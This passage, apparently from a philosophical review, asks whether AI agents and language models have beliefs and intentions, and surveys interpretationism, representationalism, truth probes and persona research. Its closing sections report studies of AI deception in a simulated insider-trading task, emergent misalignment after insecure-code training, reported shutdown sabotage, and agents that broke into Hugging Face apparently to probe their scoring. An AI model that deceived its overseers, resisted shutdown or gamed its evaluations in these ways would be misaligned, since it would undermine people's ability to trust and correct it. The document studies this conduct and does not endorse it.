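Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation had 100 turns, with only ten sensible remarks available at each, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that talks this well must be doing something else, so sensible conversation can still be good evidence of intelligence. But Block's objection to the definition still stands, since it only requires the machine to be conceivable. *Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a different reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes,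 shows its lack of intelligence.

An interpretationist could also add a modest condition on the system's internal workings, such as that it must not merely retrieve stored replies. Some such condition seems necessary for explaining actions, whether or not we call the system "intelligent". Suppose a machine that only retrieves stored replies tells someone, "Take an umbrella, because it looks like rain." It gave that advice because its programmers had stored it, and no belief about rain comes into the explanation.

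### Beliefs as states inside the agent

Representationalists require more than this. They hold that a belief is an internal state that has content and helps to cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view.

For Jerry Fodor, believing that there is a storm means having an inner sentence with that meaning, stored where it can combine with other inner sentences and lead to action. He argued mainly that this explains how thinking can be both mechanical and sensible. A computer responds only to the shapes of its symbols, but a programmer can arrange for it to draw valid conclusions. Inner sentences would also explain why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, since both thoughts have the same parts. A BDI agent's belief base fits Fodor's description almost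 exactly.

An objection comes from a remark Frankish takes from Dennett, that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This may describe the program's play well even if the program contains no statement or rule about bringing out the queen. Fodor replied that a general tendency like this need not be written down anywhere, but that the thoughts which cause particular steps of reasoning must be. This division seems sensible, because the tendency explains why the program's games look alike, while its evaluation of one position explains a single move.

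Fred Dretske asked how the content of an inner state could make any difference to what the state causes. If a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing has nothing to do with it. His answer relied on learning. Suppose some state inside an animal regularly occurs when there is a storm, and the animal learns to take shelter when it is in that state. The state now causes sheltering because it indicated storms, so its content helps to explain the behaviour. The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates the temperature, but an engineer connected it to the heating for that reason, so what the strip indicates explains the engineer's action rather than the strip's effect on the heating.

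On Dretske's view, the BDI drone is in the same position as the thermostat, because a programmer connected its belief about storms to its choice of route. If a drone had instead learned from experience to avoid storms, its belief might explain its detour. But someone could copy the learned software to a second drone, which would then behave identically without having learned anything. It would be odd if a belief explained the first drone's detour and not the second's. Dretske's theory seems better at explaining how an agent came to be disposed to act as it does than why it acted on a particular occasion.

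### Original and borrowed meaning

The words in a book have meaning only because people use them to mean something. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. People's thoughts seem to have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anybody else's interpretation. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program can never be enough to produce original intentionality. When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, they extend their own intentionality to a tool.

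Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. People outside the room regard the incoming symbols as questions and his replies as excellent answers. He does everything a computer would do when running the program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

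A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper, of which Searle is only a part. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. It doesn't quite follow that the system wouldn't understand Chinese, since a part of a person can have properties the person lacks. But he is right that good answers alone can't show that the system understands, because whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

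Searle himself thinks that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and that a machine would need equivalent powers. He doesn't identify these powers, so it is hard to check whether a machine has them. The example of the improved thermostat suggests a different account, in which a system's states come to be about the world through the system's many connections to it. Searle would object that sensors only supply more symbols.

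This dispute matters less for explaining actions than for deciding whether a machine understands. Even if a drone's record of a storm got its meaning from a programmer, the record makes the drone change course without anyone reading it, whereas a sentence in a book about a storm does nothing until somebody reads it.

### When two interpretations fit

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent's behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of planning, so there may be no single best interpretation of it. If an agent's beliefs are whatever the best interpretation ascribes to it, there may then be no single answer to what it believes.

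McCarthy thought that, in practice, only one reasonable set of beliefs would usually fit a complicated machine. He compared this to solving a coded message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. His requirement that the machine do what it believes will achieve its goals also excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that always picks the worst action for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat near-rationality as an assumption that the observer adds, but interpretationists consider it part of what "belief" and "goal" mean, so they don't count an interpretation that ignores it as a competing one.

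Even so, more than one near-rational interpretation may remain. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks they can differ more seriously. Two people may agree about most of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, but predict some of her choices differently. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each treats their own failures as noise. If they do equally well in the long run, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she really believes.

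Others look for a stricter standard. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system properly has a pattern only if a short program could carry out the interpretation. This would rule out contrived interpretations that need a long list of special cases. It may still leave ties, and then an honest explanation should give only the reasons on which the best interpretations agree. (McCarthy's definition works like this, since it counts a system as believing something only if all reasonably good ascriptions include it.)

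### Are there any beliefs at all?

Paul Churchland went further, regarding everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory of how people work, and probably a false one. It explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness, and it has hardly improved since ancient Greece. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. This view is called eliminativism.

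Critics object that nobody can believe there are no beliefs. Churchland replied that the objection assumes the theory he was questioning. If somebody denied that living things contain a vital spirit, saying that only a creature with a vital spirit could deny it would not refute them.

A better objection is that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour very well, as Churchland agreed. Dennett accepts that neuroscience will predict some of what the intentional stance treats as noise. But a neural description might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to replace talk of beliefs with it. The question is more practical for artificial agents, because engineers can inspect every part of the mechanism. If they found a description of a trained system that was as manageable as one in terms of beliefs and goals and predicted its actions better, Churchland would have a good case for giving up talk of beliefs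 for that system.

### If the mechanism is enough, what does the belief do?

Davidson's critics had complained that if physical causes are enough, mental causes have no work left to do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this into the exclusion argument. Applied to the drone's detour, it goes as follows:

1. The drone's belief that there is a storm depends on a physical state of its memory but is not identical to it, since other hardware could store the same belief.
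2. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is sufficient for it.
3. The drone's turn is a physical event, so some physical state of the drone was sufficient to cause it.
4. No event has two separate sufficient causes at the same time, except in unusual cases such as two assassins whose bullets arrive together.
5. The drone's turn is not one of these unusual cases.
6. Therefore the belief did not cause the turn.

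The same steps would apply to a person's beliefs and brain. Kim himself rejected the first step and identified a belief, in each kind of creature or machine, with whatever physical state plays its role. Many philosophers want to keep the first step because it lets a person and a drone share a belief, so they usually question the fourth.

Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. She would also have pecked at a crimson triangle and ignored a blue one, so her pecking depended on whether the triangle was red, and "scarlet" is more specific than the explanation needs. By Kim's reasoning, however, the triangle's being red did nothing, because its being scarlet was enough to make her peck.

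Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this idea into a definition in 2009, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies it to machines. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

- Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
- With that state, the agent would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances.

Someone who raises an arm to vote "yes" does so because of an intention. Without the intention the arm would have stayed down, and with it the arm would have gone up even if the person's neurons had been in a slightly different state. The exact state of the neurons doesn't make the same difference, because without it another state would probably have realised the same intention and the arm would still have gone up. On this definition, a higher-level state can therefore be the cause of an action even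 when the physical state that realises it is not.

James Woodward's version draws on experiments in which researchers recorded from neurons in monkeys that were about to reach for a target. Many different patterns of firing went with the same intended reach. To test whether the intention matters, one has to change it, letting the firing change too, and see whether the reach changes. Nobody can change an intention while keeping everything that realises it fixed, but that doesn't show that intentions have no effect.

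Kim would object that this is the wrong notion of cause, because a cause has to produce its effect and only the particular physical state does that. This is a real disagreement about causation, but someone who asks why a drone took one route rather than another wants to know what the choice depended on, which is what a difference-making account identifies. The account's first condition is the but-for test, so it needs the usual repair for cases where a backup cause would have produced the same effect.

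The reply is easier for a representationalist to use, because one can change an inner state. If a belief is only a pattern in behaviour, citing it may seem to explain behaviour in terms of itself, though Dennett denies this. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its message matters more than changing its colour. The belief it produces in its readers is the best predictor of its effect, and for Dennett that is enough to show a causal power. This shows that the sign's meaning makes a difference, but not whether a particular passer-by came in because of that belief. Finding that out may require examining what happens inside that person.

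### Artificial agents as intentional agents

List uses difference-making as one of three conditions for free will. The system must also be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, and have more than one course of action open to it. He does not claim that any current AI system meets all three conditions, but he sees no obstacle in principle to one doing so.

His view of agency revises Dennett's. For List, a system's being well explained by beliefs and desires is evidence that it has them, not what having them consists in. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, though the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. The evidence is good only if treating the system as an agent is clearly better than the alternatives. This excludes the thermostat. It also excludes a simple chess computer, which one can describe as a rule that takes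 each board position to the next. (List admits that if stating this rule requires the program's scoring of positions, one may not have got rid of its goals.)

List argues that whether an agent has alternatives depends on the level of description. The complete state of deterministic software fixes what it does next. But a drone's beliefs and goals are compatible with many exact states of its memory, and these may lead to different actions. At the level of beliefs and goals, more than one action is then possible. This fits the way people ask about agents, since someone who asks "why did it do X rather than Y?" assumes that Y was an option.

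List writes that a system may warrant talk of agency if it is too complex for other explanations to be feasible in practice. His evidence for agency therefore depends partly on what people are able to explain, and better tools for analysing software could weaken it without any change in the software. His causal condition is a firmer test because it depends on what the system's actions vary with.

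### Explaining an action when the mechanism is known

Suppose engineers have a record of every voltage in the rescue drone when it turned towards the clear waypoint. They can still correctly say that it turned because it believed there was a storm on its planned route. The drone would still have turned if its software had stored that belief at a different memory address. If it had lacked the belief, and had received no request to go that way, it would have kept to its plan. The record of voltages alone doesn't show either of these things, because it covers only what happened.

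McCarthy had similarly called a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This condition has a clear meaning only in a simplified theory that treats intentions as a separate part that can change while the rest stays the same. He warned that a useful concept like deliberate action can seem to disappear if one tries to define it in terms of the machine's complete states.

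Knowing the mechanism can also show that such an explanation is false. Suppose a bug makes the drone switch to its alternative route when it receives its 256th message, before it consults its beliefs, and that message happens to be the storm warning. The drone believes there is a storm and turns away from it, and the belief would have been a good reason to turn. An observer using the intentional stance would give the belief as the reason, and nothing in this one flight would count against that explanation. The engineers could find the mistake by sending a harmless 256th message and watching the drone turn anyway.

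## Do language models meet the conditions for having beliefs and intentions?

Engineers know where the rescue drone's software stores its beliefs, but nobody built such a store into a language model. To explain a model's action by a belief in the same way, researchers first have to define the function of a belief and then find an internal state that has that function.

### Four conditions for a belief

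Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like. One can picture a model's activations at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie further along some direction in that space than false ones, that direction is a candidate. It should meet these conditions:

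- Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, the statements it marks as true should mostly be true.
- Coherence: it should give the same verdict on two wordings of one claim and opposite verdicts on a claim and its negation. It should also work for compound sentences.
- Uniformity: it should mark truth in the same way for every subject. A model that used one direction for geography and the reverse for arithmetic would fail.
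- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

All four requirements come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people can believe falsehoods, because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs so well. They also follow Davidson, whose interpreter begins by assuming that a stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

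They look inside the model partly because they doubt that its behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. You can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. This doubt now looks too pessimistic, since Smolin and Wilder got fairly consistent decisions from capable models by offering them imaginary bets.

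### What have probes found?

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false, and the probes did well on new statements. But none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth.

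Many properties could mislead a probe in this way. Researchers can only train probes on statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to check online. They can't use "humans have free will", although a model's view on that might be more interesting.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels by searching for a direction that satisfied a version of coherence, so they didn't need to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should think that it is either even or odd. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was fragile too, and argue that too many properties other than truth are coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" is roughly as consistent as "this is true".

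Friedman and Duede (2026) review later, better results in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models separate true statements from false ones along a direction that carries over between datasets. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could fail to separate the two, which may be why the early probes failed. Dies and colleagues found that coherence remains imperfect.

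The evidence that models use such directions is harder to assess. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) reports that when researchers shifted the activations of two Llama models along them, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the directions can affect the output, but not that the models normally rely on them, and Friedman and Duede report that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein still consider the evidence unclear.

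The clearest case of a language model using what it represents comes from a small domain, the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could recover what was on each of the 64 squares with an error rate of only 1.7%. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers then changed the activations as if a black piece were white, and the model chose moves that suited the altered board. They therefore tested the explanation that the model moved where it did because it represented a particular square as black. Even so, the results depend on which concepts the researchers look for. A probe for "black" and "white" gives very different results from a probe for "mine" and "yours".

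Language models seem to represent facts about the wider world less consistently. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Chalmers reports that models edited this way advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which a change of wording alone would not explain. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who really believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

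### Believing or merely accepting?

Friedman and Duede have a more general worry that a state that meets the four conditions might be an acceptance and not a belief. Acceptance, in a sense that Bratman described in 1992, means treating something as settled enough to act on. A barrister may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. An acceptance might meet the conditions because what people accept affects what they do, is coherent to some extent and can concern any subject.

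Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas what a person accepts can change with what is at stake. Telling belief from acceptance therefore requires varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing what the agent does. Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are too coarse for this and that research should start from behaviour in many settings.

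They are right about how researchers have mostly used probes, but researchers could also run a probe while changing the stakes. Smolin and Wilder provide some behavioural evidence. When they changed the costs of a wrong decision, one number per case still predicted what capable models would decide. This is what we should expect of a belief, whereas an acceptance would probably have shifted with the costs. However, the costs in these tests were only imaginary.

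### Intentions and planned rhymes

Iwan Williams asks a similar question about intention in "Intention-like representations in language models?" Friedman and Duede summarise his findings and his conditions, which come from Bratman's planning theory.

| Condition | Do the candidates meet it? |
|---|---|
| Direction: the state's function is to make the world match its content | Plausibly |
| Distance: it can concern something that happens later | Yes, at least ten tokens ahead |
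| Abstraction: there can be many ways to satisfy it | Yes |
| Commitment: it fits with other intentions, settles the matter and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
| Planning: it belongs to a larger system of plans | Doubtful |

One of Williams's candidates for a desire or intention in a language model is the function vector. When a model is given a few examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, certain components of the network are mainly responsible for recognising the task. Researchers add together the average outputs of these components to get a vector that represents the task and makes the model carry it out. *Chatting with Bots* suggests that such vectors have the direction of fit of a desire or intention, in that the world is supposed to come to match them, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world.

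The other candidate comes from research on how Anthropic's Claude writes verse, described in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The line may mention hunger partly because the model was aiming to end it with "rabbit".

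Williams doubts that this amounts to commitment, because options the model did not choose still influence what it writes. For example, a model that has settled on "hat" for its rhyme may write a line that would also suit "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people do this too, since someone with a good fallback often carries out their first plan in a way that keeps the fallback open.

This reply is fair, but it only shows that the behaviour is compatible with commitment. Bratman's agents also stop deliberating once they have decided, and only further experiments could show that a model does. Ten tokens is also very short compared with the hours some agents now work. For those agents, a plan in their written notes seems a better candidate for an intention than an activation that matters for one line of verse, provided the agent sticks to the notes.

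### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy a condition from each. The models' internal states carry information about the world, as in the model trained on Othello, and affect the models' output. Models can also reason with these states. The states share the structure of what they represent. For example, a model's representations of colours are related to one another much as the colours are. Finally, training selected these states, as evolution selected the states of animals.

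Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence that language models have representations quite strong, but they don't think representation is enough for beliefs and desires. These also require stable dispositions to act, so a model's outputs must be steady enough to be best explained as serving goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive of this but not decisive.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. This argument is unlikely to persuade a sceptic, who will probably deny that models really answer questions and say that they only produce text that looks like answers. On desire, Friedman and Duede explain, Cappelen and Dever require a system to have enough features from a list of typical ones, none of which is essential. For example, a system that desires something tends to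 act to bring it about, and information about it tends to capture the system's attention. Pleasure is also on the list.

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from interpretationism. Since a language model can behave very differently in different conversations, they look beyond the model for something to which one could ascribe a coherent and fairly simple set of attitudes.

Another argument concerns names. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that a language model is like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on what people have written but creates no new content. They first defend this view against the objection that models produce new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human writing on which the model draws.

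It is harder to explain how new names refer to things. If a model finds an unknown fault in a program and keeps calling it "the Tuesday bug", the name seems to refer to that fault. The reference can't come from earlier writing, because no person had used the name that way. One explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for the fault. This argument works only if the name refers to something before a reader takes it up.

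### The case for caution

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns against using words such as "knows" and "believes" for language models, which imitate human language so well that people easily come to see them as more human than they are. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Shanahan also argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences of words.

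They reply that this confuses what training rewarded with how the trained system earns the reward. Evolution rewarded having descendants, and people still came to track the truth because doing so helped them have descendants. The reply is sound, but it only shows that a text predictor could have beliefs. It also doesn't answer Shanahan's later point that a model can play a wide range of characters, such as a doctor, a villain or a conspiracy theorist. If a model says that the moon landing was faked while playing a conspiracy theorist, we shouldn't conclude that the model believes it.

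Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean something only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first claim is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying kind, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point is general. Any string of marks could mean countless things, so something about the speaker has to connect it with the conventions of a particular language.

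For the second claim, they point out that a model converts text into numbers, and that "bat" gets the same numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and they see nothing in the network that marks its input as language. In their view, if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

The point about "bat" holds only at the input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates the representation of a word using the words before it, so the model can represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. The argument that a model can only intend to predict tokens, because it learned by predicting them, relies on an inference that Herrmann and Levinstein reject.

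Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply instead that words can get their meaning from a community. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false claim from a website can still use his name to talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor, so a speaker must at least intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a slight intention of this kind may be necessary, but see no clear argument that models can't have it.

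Lederman and Mahowald's argument, like this one, links meaning to intention. If a name invented by a model has a meaning, that is a reason to think the model has intentions, but if the model has no intentions, the name means nothing until a person uses it. Evidence about the model's intentions would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the work on planned rhymes.

### A log of thoughts

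Chalmers proposes setting aside whether models have minds and working on what he calls thought logging, which would record a system's important attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, an 80% degree of belief that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An extended version would also show which attitudes led to which. People could then use the log to explain a trained system's actions, much as they use the log of a BDI agent.

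Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to tell what it believes or intends. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because the system may have that outcome as a goal or only expect it. A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active or significant attitudes.

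Chalmers found that existing methods fell well short of the open-ended log he wanted. One method breaks a model's activations down into millions of separate features. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But such features mostly represent concepts rather than whole propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes for names and countries with another that detects which belong together, which let them identify facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance, and Chalmers knew of no good way to extend probes to goals. Natural language autoencoders have since come closer to producing the log he wanted, but their output is not reliable.

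To avoid disputes about minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says the systems people talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has real beliefs.

The term "quasi-belief" is useful for discussing what models do without first settling what belief is, but it is less useful for explaining their actions. Block's imaginary machine, which holds conversations by looking up stored replies, would have quasi-beliefs about any subject it discussed, but none of them would cause its replies. A thought log that listed only quasi-beliefs could therefore help someone predict a system's actions without recording what caused them.

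There may also be no single correct log, because incompatible interpretations can fit an agent equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that the log's contents would then depend on the choices of whoever designed the logging system. It concludes that one must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

This is a serious objection to a log that claims to be complete, but a less serious one to individual entries. In the Othello experiment, researchers changed the model's representation of a square, and its moves changed accordingly. A rival interpretation of the model would also have to explain that result.

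### Whose beliefs are they?

A log also needs a name at the top. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates for the thing that has the beliefs:

- The model, meaning the network and its parameters. But the same model may be cheerful in one conversation and menacing in another.
- The hardware. But one conversation may run on computers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and each computer may handle many conversations at once.
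- One conversation's run of a model, wherever the computing happens. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance.
- A thread, which is a whole conversation even if the company switches models partway through. Chalmers favours this.
- A persona, meaning a stable character with its own beliefs, values and traits, which a model can adopt again and again.

Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a conversation are too weakly connected for anything except the transcript to persist from one to the next. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model also reuses what it computed at earlier steps. In a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, and a model uses such links to carry forward its plan to end on "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin also use this point to argue against threads. If another model took over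 after "His hunger", it would have the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

The case for personas comes from experiments in which training a model on a narrow task changed its whole character. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while a model trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers found directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as malice, and could strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting the activations along its direction.

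In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Scoring the same set of answers in different ways also gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Unusual training may therefore disturb a model's behaviour without giving it an evil persona, though this is unlikely to explain a misalignment rate as high as half.

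Personas also affect truth probes. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction separating true claims from false ones depends on the persona the model has adopted. A probe may therefore pick up what the character takes to be true. If the probe's reading changes with the role, it can't settle whether Gemini, for example, had a new belief or was playing a role when it said that it was Qwen.

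Beckmann and Butlin consider three views worth keeping, on which the mind belongs to one conversation's run of a model, to a persona within that run, or to a persona across all of the model's runs. The narrower views seem safer for explaining a single action, because an explanation based on what one run represented doesn't cover thousands of other runs, which may have represented something else. If a user's prompt changes the model's persona halfway through the conversation, the explanation should also identify the persona that was active at the time of the action.

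### Whose objective is it?

A language model's intention can be real even if it comes from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) studies this problem in cases of apparent deception. It begins with a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and that it won't admit it, although nothing in it aims to deceive anyone.

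Shkolnikov shows that when a language model reports an earlier decision, the report may be no evidence that it had formed an intention. He told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten. Each model's runs had contained exactly the same text up to that question, so its internal state was also the same, and no run could have held a secret choice that the others lacked. When the prompt supplied a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep a secret choice that they had been given.

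Other experiments adapt a well-known test in which a model plays an AI trader that has acted on a tip about a merger. The trader's manager asks whether it had inside information. Before any answer was chosen at random, Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured denying it.

The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not already know about the tip than when she did. So the preference depended partly on whether the answer could mislead her. But the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording. In Gemma it was 59 points for positively phrased questions and 8 for negatively phrased ones.

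He then gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. In Gemma, this raised the preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits. When concealment lost the profits, the objective still raised the preference by 3 points, although a trader who cared only about returns would have become more honest. Qwen showed the same pattern. The result is tentative, because checks suggested that the models had not reliably taken in what concealment would cost. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an agent acts for the objective in its prompt just because the objective changes its behaviour.

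Giving a motive for concealment also had much less effect than giving the method. Telling Alpha to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with a prompt that gave only the objective and the circumstances.

Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment he knows of has shown a deceptive objective to be a model's own, because the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software could always have supplied it. This is a very strict standard. People also get their aims from parents, employers and books, and we don't say that a nurse's wish to help patients belongs to the nursing school. What an agent aims at is a separate question from where it got the aim, and the first can have an answer when the second does not. The rescue drone, for example, had the goal of visiting the clear waypoint even though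 it got that goal from the controller.

A more practical test is whether an objective persists when the prompt changes. If a model conceals trades only when told to protect profits, the instruction explains the concealment. If it conceals them under many different instructions, including some that give it a reason to be honest, the explanation has to include some feature of the model, however that feature arose.

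Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and what causes that behaviour. They say a claim about intent needs the last kind, which means intervening on the supposed cause and ruling out other explanations. A good example they give is work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in several models' activations that seemed to control whether the model refused harmful requests. When they removed it, the refusals stopped, while the models' general abilities stayed about the same.

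Research on deception and self-preservation often falls short of this standard. Gupta and colleagues found that two published deception probes often labelled harmless material deceptive, including sarcasm and an actor rehearsing a dishonest line. Researchers have also reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

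Critics may object that waiting for such evidence is dangerous if the risks are severe. Gupta and colleagues agree that behaviour alone can justify monitoring and other precautions. A company can restrict an agent that keeps breaking out of its test environment even if the reason is unknown.

Shkolnikov applies his argument to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He says their prompt gave them the objective and the surrounding software kept them going, so the incident is strong evidence of a risk but not of malicious agency. He seems right about malice, but his argument doesn't explain the break-in. The prompt set a cybersecurity task, but METR found that most of the agents seemed to act mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They may have seen this as a way to complete the task, or training may have left them with a habit of looking for the scoring. Giving the same model tasks with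 no score would help distinguish these two explanations.
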